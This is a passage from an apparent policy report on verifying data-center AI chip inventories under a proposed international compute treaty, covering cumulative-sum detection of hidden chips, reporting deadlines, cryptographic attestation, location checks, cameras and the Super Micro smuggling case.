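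The next table shows an invented run with an alarm level of 100. The operator is honest for three months and then adds 30 hidden chips a month.

| Month | Hidden chips added | Unexplained gain observed | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 51 | 36 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 27 |
| 6 | 30 | 58 | 70 |
| 7 | 30 | 11 | 66 |
| 8 | 30 | 35 | 86 |
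| 9 | 30 | 14 | 85 |
| 10 | 30 | 47 | 117 (alarm) |

No single month reaches 60, so the simpler test would have missed the cheating entirely. The cumulative sum passes 100 in month 10, after seven months of cheating and 210 hidden chips. This is close to the average result, because errors cancel out on average and the sum grows by 15 chips a month, reaching 105 after seven months. The sum was last at zero in month 3, which suggests that the cheating began in month 4, so inspectors should start with that month's deliveries.

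All of this assumes that the monthly data are genuine. Avenhaus and colleagues make the same assumption for their nuclear tests and warn that real safeguards would also have to verify the operator's figures. If the operator's software leaves the hidden chips out of every monthly list, the unexplained gain stays near zero and the test never triggers an alarm. The test needs data from a source that the operator does not control, such as suppliers' delivery records or a scan run by the inspectors.

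### False alarms and delay

A lower alarm level detects cheating sooner but flags honest operators more often. The next table gives averages, assuming errors with a standard deviation of 20 chips, a hidden gain of 30 a month and an allowance of 15. The first four rows come from tables in the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a statistical software manual. The last row uses an approximation from Bourazas.

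| Alarm level (chips) | Months until the alarm | Chips hidden by then | Months between false alarms at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 | 82 | 43 |
| 45 | 3.7 | 112 | 140 |
| 60 | 4.7 | 142 | 443 |
| 90 | 6.7 | 202 | 4,252 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 220 | about 9,200 |

Raising the level from 60 to 90 adds two months of delay and makes false alarms almost ten times rarer. Rarer false alarms matter because an agreement could cover many sites. At a level of 60, a single site would produce one false alarm in 443 months, but 100 sites would produce one about every four and a half months. At a level of 100, those 100 sites would produce one about every eight years.

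Inspectors may also want to look for unexplained losses, since missing chips could be running at an undeclared site. They would need a second sum for losses, and using both sums would halve the time between false alarms.

These intervals are reliable only if one month's error is independent of the next. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gave one every 38 when high results tended to follow high ones, and one every 743 when high results tended to follow low ones. Either pattern could occur at a data center. A database error that miscounts every server of one model would push the results for several months in the same direction. Late booking would produce the second pattern, because the same chips appear as a surplus one month and cancel out when staff enter them the next.

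In one simulation by Avenhaus and colleagues, someone removed 30 kilograms of plutonium over 40 of the 60 accounting periods. A cumulative-sum test on the raw balances detected the loss only 7.5% of the time, barely more than its 5% chance of a false alarm. When they corrected the balances for the links between periods, a cumulative-sum test was the best of the practical methods they compared and came close to the highest possible detection rate. Inspectors at a data center would need a year or two of ordinary records to learn the usual pattern of its errors before they could trust an alarm level.

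### How the limit sets the alarm level

When the allowance is half the hidden gain, the sum grows half as fast as the number of hidden chips, so the operator has hidden about twice the alarm level by the time the alarm sounds. Negotiators can therefore set the alarm level by halving the number of chips they are willing to let a site hide. Suppose that limit is 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the newest chips count as four each, the limit is 250 chips, and the alarm level should be no higher than 125. A level of 100 would be safer, because the delay before the alarm is an average and some cases will take longer.

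A patient operator could still stay below the allowance. If the site gained only 10 hidden chips a month, subtracting 15 would keep returning the sum to zero. By the same approximation, an alarm at level 100 would take about 142 months to trigger, by which time the operator would have hidden about 1,420 chips. A second test with an allowance of 5 and a level of 160 would detect this operator in about 29 months, after 290 chips, with a false alarm about every 61 years. But each added test brings its own false alarms, so adding more and more tests is not a solution.

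Inspectors can also catch slow growth by testing a yearly total. Avenhaus and colleagues show that when a cheat can choose the timing, the most reliable test for a given total loss uses only the overall balance and ignores the intermediate accounts. If an operator hid 10 chips a month, the yearly total would include 120 hidden chips, against a standard deviation of about 69 from innocent errors. A test that gives honest sites a 5% chance of a false alarm each year would catch the operator slightly more than half the time. Because inspectors would get the result only at the end of the year, it makes sense to use the yearly total alongside the monthly test.

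Some limits are too small for any of these tests. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, four Rubin GPUs outside a declared facility could form a forbidden cluster. An alarm set at two chips would be useless at a site that typically has 20 innocent errors a month. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to account for every missing chip individually.

Combining results from many sites can help detect cheating organized by a government. If 100 sites each hide 30 chips a month, no single site looks suspicious at first, but the country gains 3,000. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the national total would be only about 200 chips, and the total would reveal the scheme in the first month. But a single site hiding 30 chips would be easy to miss in the national total, where errors are around 200. Inspectors therefore need to run the test for each site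 and for the whole country.

Better records would help more than any adjustment to the alarm level. If the site halved its typical error to 10 chips a month, inspectors could lower the alarm level to 23 and still expect a false alarm only once in about 5,900 months, according to *XCHART Statement*. They would then catch a hidden gain of 30 chips a month after an average of 2.2 months, when 66 chips had been added, instead of after seven months and 210 chips.

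## What changes would operators have to report, and how soon?

Inspectors can dismiss a difference between the recorded hardware and what they find only if the operator has reported the change that caused it. An agreement therefore has to specify which changes operators report and how soon. Loose deadlines would leave inspectors with an outdated hardware list, while very strict ones might make technicians wait for permission to fix a broken server.

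Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed reporting rules proposed so far. A US export program for foreign data centers is another model, and it requires fewer reports and sets looser deadlines.

### Article V of the draft treaty

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to gather its covered chip clusters in declared facilities and submit a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspection organization the treaty would create. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the AI chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects between them. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days.

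The rules for moving chips are tighter. A government must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within the country or across a border. The technical body has to approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch. In a safety or security emergency, the government can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. The technical body then verifies that the transfer took place as reported.

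Article V counts broken and retired chips as working until officials certify their destruction. It also forbids salvaging or reselling their components without express permission, so a repair firm would need permission to take a good part from one dead chip to fix another.

These duties fall on governments, so an operator would presumably report to an authority in its own country. That authority would then pass the information on, which would take up some of the time allowed.

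At the 100,000-chip site, with a five-year service life and Delta's failure rate, the operator would replace 5,042 chips in 90 days, so about 5% of the register would be wrong just before each update. Inspectors can correct much of this using the transfer notices, by adding approved deliveries to the last register and subtracting approved removals. The first register is a bigger problem, because about 6,700 entries would already be out of date if the operator counted its chips on day 1 and the government filed the list on day 120. The count should therefore take place close to the filing date.

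Under Article V, the register includes interconnects, but the 14-day notice applies only to chips. An operator that connected four groups of 25,000 H100s the day after a register update could wait 89 days to report the connection. At 40% of their rated speed, the 100,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, four times as many as one group could.

Scher and colleagues can accept this gap because their treaty limits training runs, and on-site inspectors would monitor what the chips compute. An agreement that limited how many chips can work together would need much earlier notice of new links.

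### Counting the notices

The number of notices depends on what "transfer" means, which isn't among the 20 terms the draft defines. Suppose a technician replaces a failed H100 with a spare from a storeroom. If any movement of a chip counts as a transfer, the operator must give notice and wait 14 days. A narrower reading would count only chips that leave a site or change hands.

The narrow reading fits the text better. Article V gives inspectors access to transport hubs and mentions routing, custody and receipt for international transfers. These provisions make little sense for moving a part from the storeroom to a rack. But a treaty should not leave the point to interpretation, since a hostile inspector could use the broad reading to delay every repair.

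The next table counts chip movements at the site over 90 days, assuming it is not growing and replaces each chip with one other.

| Movement | Chips in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Spares moved into racks to replace failed chips | 111 |
| Failed chips sent away | 111 |
| New spares delivered | 111 |
| New chips delivered for the refresh | 4,931 |
| Retired chips sent away | 4,931 |
| Total | 10,195 |

If every movement needed its own notice, the operator would file 113 a day. The narrow reading removes only the first row, so it hardly changes the total. Letting one notice cover a whole shipment would reduce the number far more, and the draft seems to allow this, since it refers to a planned transfer of "AI chips" in the plural. With one delivery and one collection a week, the site would need 26 notices in 90 days. Each delivery would contain about 390 chips.

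Twenty-six approvals a quarter is manageable for one site, but with 100 such sites, the technical body would have to decide on about 10,400 shipments a year. The draft sets no deadline for these decisions, so the wait would be at least 14 days and could be much longer. Delaying one weekly delivery by an extra week would cost about $180,000 in lost rent at Zeoli's price for an H100, and presumably more for newer chips.

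Politics could cause worse delays. The draft's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block an ordinary hardware upgrade in the other's data centers. The veto reassures each side that the inspectors cannot be used against it, but applying it to routine shipments seems unwise.

Inspectors would also learn little about growth from counting notices. If the site expanded by 50% a year, it could still receive one delivery a week, with about 1,200 chips in each instead of 390. The number of notices would stay at 26, so inspectors would have to look at the contents of each notice.

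### What a 14-day wait would do to repairs

Under the broad reading, operators would have to wait at least two weeks to replace any failed chip. The effect depends on how much equipment has to stop during that time.

| Equipment out of use for each failed chip | Chips idle at any time, Delta's rate | Chips idle at any time, ten times Delta's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 17 | 173 |
| An eight-chip server | 138 | 1,381 |
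| A 72-chip rack | 1,243 | about 12,000 |

At Delta's rate, even losing whole servers would idle only 0.14% of the site. The operator would lose about $3.3 million a year in rent, out of the $2.4 billion the chips would earn if rented all the time. An operator with 5,000 spares already installed and connected could cover 138 missing chips without moving any hardware, because software would reassign the work.

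The wait would be a serious problem only if failures were much more frequent or if one bad chip stopped a whole rack. If both were true, about 12% of the site would be idle. Operators are moving toward large racks, such as the 72-chip Rubin system, so a rule that seems harmless for eight-chip servers could become expensive. A sensible treaty would let operators swap in declared spares without waiting.

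Under the narrow reading, sending a server back to its manufacturer for repair still counts as a transfer, and so does its return. The operator can install a spare server on the first day and keep the broken one in a storeroom for two weeks. It can also give notice of the return while the manufacturer is still repairing the server. If technicians send away a whole eight-chip server for each failure, the extra two weeks keep about 138 more chips out of use at Delta's rate.

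The emergency exception would cover safety and security emergencies, such as a leaking cooling pipe that threatened 2,000 chips, but not ordinary failures. However, its reporting deadline, "as soon as practicable", is vague, and an operator could invent an emergency to move chips without prior approval. A 24-hour limit for the first report would leave enough time to deal with the leak.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

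The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, created this program in October 2024. It let approved data centers abroad receive American AI chips without a separate license for each export. Data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could not join. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what operators had to report.

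| | Article V of the draft treaty | Data Center Validated End User program |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report | At least every 90 days | Twice a year, by January 15 and July 15 |
| Main contents | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects | Current inventory, who received the chips and when, how they are used, and by which customers |
| Moving chips within a country | 14 days' notice and approval | Allowed only between the same owner's approved sites |
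| Other important changes | In the next register | Reported "promptly" |
| Visits | Inspection of the facility and of transfers | On-site reviews, including records |

The program was designed to stop companies from diverting or misusing chips, so it required more information about customers than about hardware. The reporting rules do not mention serial numbers or removals. A chip that arrived on January 1 might not appear in a report until July 15, 195 days later. The 100,000-chip site would replace about 10,200 chips in half a year.

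The duty to report changes promptly partly compensates for the slow schedule. Applicants had to describe their network, security and plans for using the computing capacity, and BIS treated these descriptions as statements that had to remain true. An operator that connected four separate clusters would arguably have had to report the change long before the next half-yearly inventory. But the rule does not define "promptly" in days or list which changes are material, so two honest operators could reach different conclusions about what to report and when.

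It also required exporters to send the data center a written list of what each shipment contained, though one list could cover several shipments. If these suppliers sent the same list to inspectors, the inspectors would have a delivery record that did not come from the operator.

In the notice, BIS estimates that each submission through its licensing system takes 29.4 minutes. That system handles license applications rather than chip movements, so the figure is only a rough guide to the time reporting would take. At that rate, 10,195 separate notices would take about 5,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly ten people full time for the 90 days. The 26 shipment notices would take about 13 hours.

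The data center program has probably ended, though its legal status is not entirely clear. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export limits that also used the program. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the new rule also removed the data center program.

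Gayed's investment newsletter is weak evidence on a point of law. The program also predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have canceled the 2025 changes and kept the original version. An operator who wanted to rely on the program would need to check the current text of section 748.15 of the export regulations.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

From 2009, BIS held that renting out computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not legally import by renting them in another country.

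The new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Suppliers need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing capacity to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 has 15,824, so about 758 H100s, or 86 Rubin GPUs, would reach it.

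Some of the changes that matter for a capacity limit can also trigger this license requirement. Suppose two data centers each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Neither reaches the threshold. If the owner links the sites so that they work as a single system, they count as one under the rule, and their 800 H100s exceed the threshold.

An upgrade can have the same effect. If a customer rents 500 H100s and the operator replaces them with chips 2.5 times as fast, the total rises from 7.9 million to 19.8 million. The duty applies to changes after the original export, so being below the threshold when the chips arrived does not exempt an operator that later crosses it. Data centers that already provide this much capacity to such companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, to continue.

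But the rule does not require operators to report repairs and upgrades as such, or create a general register of chips. Operators have to investigate who owns their customers, and in practice they will need to know how much capacity each customer uses. They need a license only if the threshold and the other conditions are met.

The main regular reporting duty is a condition of an exemption. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for US-headquartered companies if someone reports the transactions. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor makes the report. Gayed says these reports are monthly and began on December 1, 2026. Since the duty falls on whoever supplies or transfers the chips, the reports probably record deliveries, not which chips have failed or where the working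 ones are installed.

### A graded scheme

Both texts contain useful parts, but neither separates routine repairs from growth very well. The following scheme combines their rules and adapts them to a site with a cap on total capacity. Deadlines not taken from either text are suggestions.

| | Like-for-like repair | Refresh within an approved plan | Added racks, faster chips outside the plan, or joined networks |
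|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff replace a chip with a declared spare of the same model | Chips arrive or leave under a plan approved for the year | The change would increase a quantity that the agreement limits |
| Deadline | Automatic log entry within 24 hours | Monthly summary, within seven days of the month's end | At least 14 days before the change, with a decision due by the end of that period |
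| Content | Both serial numbers, the model, the rack position, the time and the old chip's new location | All serial numbers in and out, models, destinations of old chips and the new total in H100-equivalents | Models, numbers, new links, power supply, and totals before and after |
| If the report is missing | Three days to correct it, after which inspectors investigate the swap as an unexplained difference | No more deliveries under the plan until the summary arrives | Operator disconnects the new equipment or links until inspectors have checked them |

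In a normal year, the site's computers would log about 450 repairs, and its staff would send 12 summaries and one refresh plan. The operator would have to give advance notice only if it wanted to expand or depart from the plan. Under Article V, it would instead need about 104 shipment approvals a year, even with weekly batches.

Repairs should be logged automatically because staff sometimes forget to record them and, as at the Westinghouse fuel plant, are away at weekends. A server can usually report the serial numbers of its own chips when it restarts, so most repairs need no manual entry, except that staff would still have to record where they put the failed chip. To meet the 24-hour deadline, the log would have to go directly to inspectors, with a copy to the government.

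In an annual refresh plan, the operator would state how many chips it intends to replace, which models it will install, and how much capacity the site will have afterwards. Approval should be automatic if the total stays under the cap. Inspectors would then check only the arithmetic, and a rival government could not use its veto to delay a competitor's upgrades.

The disadvantage is that inspectors would learn about individual swaps later than under Article V. An operator that began to exceed its plan on the first day of a month might not have to report it for 37 days. If it installed 1,000 unapproved chips in that time, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, it would gain 2,500 H100-equivalents. Supplier lists would reveal the chips sooner, unless the supplier also failed to report them. Requiring weekly summaries instead of monthly ones would be reasonable for a site close to its cap.

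Operators would still give 14 days' notice of growth, as in Article V. That is long enough for inspectors to arrange a visit, since the draft suggests they should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and short compared with the time needed to order racks and install power. For new network links, the notice should describe the largest group of chips that could work together. If the site has optical switches, the operator should report every arrangement it intends to use, because it cannot give 14 days' notice each time software moves the switches' mirrors.

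Operators could exploit an exemption for small additions by splitting a large expansion into pieces. One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs adds 291 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. If the agreement ignored additions below 300, an operator could install a rack every week and add more than 15,000 H100-equivalents in a year without reporting them. An exemption would be safer if its limit applied to the total added since the last approval.

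Operators would classify their own hardware changes, so a dishonest operator could log a faster chip as a like-for-like replacement. The scheme therefore depends on inspectors' ability to check the log against the hardware.

Penalties also need to match the seriousness of the violation. Article V sets no penalty for a late register. Elsewhere, the draft has a dispute process and allows other countries to disable a persistent violator's chips, which would be far out of proportion to a missing repair log. The US program could suspend or revoke all or part of a data center's authorization, and a similar penalty could work here. An operator that repeatedly missed deadlines could lose the right to send monthly summaries and have to seek approval for each shipment. That would cost an honest but disorganized company some money without treating it as a treaty violator.

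### Trade secrets and security

A complete register would be useful to people other than inspectors. A competitor could learn which chips a company had bought, how it connected them and when it planned to expand. The register could also reveal how often a manufacturer's chips fail, which the manufacturer might want to keep private. An attacker could use the list of equipment and links to decide what to sabotage.

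Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry, but argue that the danger from superintelligent AI justifies both. Governments that consider this danger less likely will want more protection for their companies before they agree.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. A register would add information about small sites and about what the large ones contain. The draft's commentary also describes an advantage of gathering chips in known places: they would be easier to disable, which would deter countries from breaking the agreement. A country that fears an attack may see this as a reason to refuse, much as Iran has objected that inspections could help its enemies choose targets.

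One response is to limit who sees the details. START I had a separate classified agreement for exchanging site diagrams and coordinates. For training runs, the draft treaty lets inspectors review code and data on site but forbids them to remove storage devices. Operators could likewise keep the full register at the data center and send other governments only the site's total capacity. An agreement limited to hardware could also omit the customer lists that the US program required.

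Reporting only totals would protect most trade secrets, but other governments would have to trust the inspection organization to check the figures. The draft is designed for countries that don't trust each other. It supports independent verification by the United States and China, which would both want to see more than a total.

Cryptography offers a compromise. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If the data changes, so does the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data. For each chip, the operator would combine the serial number, model and rack position with a long random number and calculate a hash. It would send inspectors 100,000 hashes and keep the entries private. Serial numbers often follow a pattern, so without the random numbers a rival could hash every likely entry and look for matches.

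During a visit, inspectors would choose 300 hashes at random. The operator would reveal the matching entries and their random numbers, and the inspectors would recalculate the hashes and check the entries against the chips in the racks. The operator could not rewrite an entry after learning that inspectors had chosen it, because the hash would no longer match. The sample would be as likely to include a false entry as a sample of the same size from an open register. Four visits a year would reveal at most 1,200 entries.

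Inspectors could not work out the site's total capacity from a single list of hashes. Suppose the operator has 80,000 H100s and 20,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast, for a total of 130,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate based on 300 revealed entries would have a margin of error of about 6,800 H100-equivalents. The operator can avoid this by sending a separate list for each model. Inspectors then count 80,000 hashes on one list and 20,000 on the other, and use the sample to check that the chips are on the right lists. This reveals the mix of models but keeps the serial numbers and positions secret.

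Hashes with random numbers also make it harder to notice that two sites have listed the same chip, because each site's hash would be different. An operator could exploit this by moving chips between sites before inspections, as a nuclear operator might borrow fuel assemblies. Inspectors could visit several sites at once and compare the revealed entries, but two samples of 300 would rarely include the same chip. It would be better for every site to also calculate a second code from only the serial number and a secret key shared with the inspection organization, so that the same chip would have the same code everywhere. Anyone who stole the key and the codes could test guesses about which chips a site has, so the organization would have to guard both as carefully as an open register.

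## How can inspectors check that a reported repair or replacement took place?

Suppose a repair log records that a technician replaced a failed H100 with another in the same slot. Inspectors who accept the entry will change two serial numbers on the register. The running account will balance even if the entry is false, because it is compiled from reports and labels. To confirm the repair, inspectors have to establish that the new chip is in the slot and is the model in the log, and that the old chip went where the operator says it did. A US smuggling case shows how people can fake this kind of evidence.

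### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. The indictment, as summarized in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

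The server maker's compliance staff wanted to see the machines. According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing the real ones. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

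Much of the story is still an allegation. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set to start in March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The third man, a former sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

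The replicas only had to fool people who compared labels with a list. An inspector who chose five servers at random and asked staff to switch them on would have had a 97% chance of finding a fake, even if half the servers were real.

### Labels and attestation

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection could guard against this. The operator sends its inventory, rack map, delivery logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors in advance. On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's credentials. They then read serial numbers from a random sample of chips, look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and probe the equipment to confirm that it works.

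Reading a label shows only that the label is present, so inspectors who read a random sample of labels won't detect a convincing forgery, however large the sample is.

Attestation is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and publishes a matching key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector uses the published key to check the signature. The number is different each time, so an old reply can't be reused. If the manufacturer also lists the model for each key, the check would expose a Rubin GPU with an H100's label.

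Avellar and Grunewald suggest using labels for a quick check and attestation to confirm the result, since attestation takes more time and resources. That is true in a warehouse, where somebody has to connect each server, but in a running data center, software could test all 100,000 chips without anyone walking to a rack.

A valid reply shows that a chip is switched on, but not where it is, because the operator's network carries the message and could forward it to a chip in another building. During a visit, inspectors could cut the power to a server and see whether the right eight chips stop responding. This would normally interrupt a job. Just after a repair, however, the server is already off, so inspectors could watch it start and check which new identities appear.

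The method also depends on the key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies keeping the key secret as the main security problem for remote location checks. An ordinary computer with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer's list of keys. China might not want to rely on an American company's list, and the United States would probably have the same objection to a Chinese company's list.

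### Location by signal delay

Timing a chip's reply shows roughly where it is. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip can be at most about 200 kilometers from the server.

An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send a signal faster than light. An operator can still cheat because ordinary internet routes are much slower than that limit. If the landmark's software assumes a slow route, an operator with a fast private fiber line can make a distant chip seem close. Someone who takes control of a landmark server can also fake the response times.

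This check is cheap for what it offers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Georgetown research center CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually precise enough for export officials, who mostly want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But an inspector enforcing a capacity limit may need to tell a declared data center from an undeclared one across town, which signal delay cannot do.

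### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the total, equal to at most about 7% of the H100s that NVIDIA was expected to ship in 2024 alone.

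NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool should become more widely used. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. NVIDIA has not given a start date.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval lawmakers needed to include it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it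 was not yet law on December 4.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's new requirement for neoclouds suggests that at least some tracking is practical.

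The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism, and lets the department choose which kind. Location checks, "periodic" audits or inventories would all qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require inspections to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection seems right, because a fixed inspection date would give a smuggler time to unpack thousands of dummy servers and put new stickers on them.

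The act would be of limited use for a treaty that also covered the United States, because it applies to chips sent abroad and would give inspectors no information about U.S. data centers.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald also propose requiring owners to send in chips for examination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would first create a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. The bureau or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random and ask the owners to ship those exact chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip against the registry and export records, then return it.

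Owners might have only 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, which makes it difficult to fetch one from another country first. But a flight from China to Southeast Asia takes only a few hours, so Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. This makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorized place. A late chip, a missing chip or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

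The staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognize a replica or a chip that carries another chip's identifier. To limit the cost, the program could start in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would barely notice the extra work. Data centers already have staff and procedures for routine replacements, about nine a year in a fleet of 2,000 chips. The bureau could also keep a stock of chips to lend to owners while it examines theirs.

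The burden stays small only if the bureau requests few chips, and so small a sample can detect only large-scale smuggling. The table shows the chance that a request to an owner of 2,000 chips includes at least one missing chip.

| Requests a year | Half the chips are missing | 10% are missing | 1% are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 61% | 9% |
| 278 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

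Nine requests would double the usual number of replacements and would almost certainly catch an owner who had sold half the fleet. To catch an owner who had sold 20 chips, the bureau would have to request about 30 times as many chips as fail in a year.

At the 100,000-chip site, 300 requests every 90 days would come to 1,200 a year. That is almost three times the number of failures, but only 6% of all chip replacements, including planned refresh. If each chip were away for a week, the site would lose about $550,000 of its $2.4 billion in annual rent, at Zeoli's price for an H100. The cost would be higher if technicians had to send a whole board or server for one chip.

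An international inspectorate could avoid the shipping by setting up a test bench at the data center. Inspectors would name a serial number, staff would bring the chip within an hour or two, and the inspectors would plug it into their own equipment and request attestation. This would also work for spares in a storeroom but, like any check that starts from a list, it would not find chips the operator never registered.

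### Loading doors and cameras

Watching the building can reveal unregistered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras, mainly to check that none leave. To verify a limit on capacity, the cameras would also have to detect chips being brought in.

Two inspectors, one from each side of the agreement, could together check a weekly delivery of about 390 chips in a working day. Reading every label would take six and a half hours at one a minute. The inspectors would compare the delivery with the supplier's list before anyone took the equipment into the server hall.

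A person could still carry in a few chips by hand, which was not possible with the missiles at Votkinsk. But chips need servers, and new servers and racks are too bulky to hide in a bag. Watching the loading doors should therefore be good at detecting added racks but poor at detecting a few chips swapped into existing servers.

Cameras above the racks can help with those swaps. Every repair in the log should have matching footage of a technician at that rack. If the footage shows a technician opening a server and the log has no entry, the operator has to explain it. Many of the explanations will be routine, because technicians also open servers to fix cables and storage drives. Inspectors could run attestation after each visit to a rack to find out whether any chips had changed.

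Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace a live camera feed with AI-generated video of a normal server hall. To prevent this, they propose using cameras that each hold their own cryptographic identity, sending encrypted video straight to the auditor, and placing each camera in view of another that would record any tampering. They also suggest borrowing the "laser curtain" from nuclear inspections, which combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to defeat both kinds of sensor at once.

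Where fixed cameras are impractical, a staff member can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions remotely. The auditor might ask the person to hold up a code or open a particular server. This would let the auditor quickly check a repair on the day it happened, although a video walkthrough is easier to fake than an in-person visit.

In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the dummy servers, and prosecutors later published the pictures. Such footage is most useful if inspectors receive it before they accept the inventory.

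### Supplier records

Inspectors can use a supplier's records to confirm a replacement without relying on the operator. Avellar and Grunewald propose taking a random sample of chips and tracing each one through contracts, shipping documents, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. If the log lists a new H100 as arriving on Monday, the seller should have a record of sending it.

This is easiest when the data center buys directly from NVIDIA or a server builder such as Dell. Other chips pass through one of a few large distributors and then one of many small resellers, which makes them harder to trace. People can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low when it is used alone. The Super Micro indictment supports that rating, because two of the accused held senior jobs at the supplier and allegedly helped prepare false records.

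Warranty records could help inspectors check which chips were removed. If an operator returns a failed chip for a free replacement, the manufacturer or server builder normally records its serial number. Inspectors could match those records against the repair log. Chips that were out of warranty or that the operator scrapped would not appear in the warranty records.

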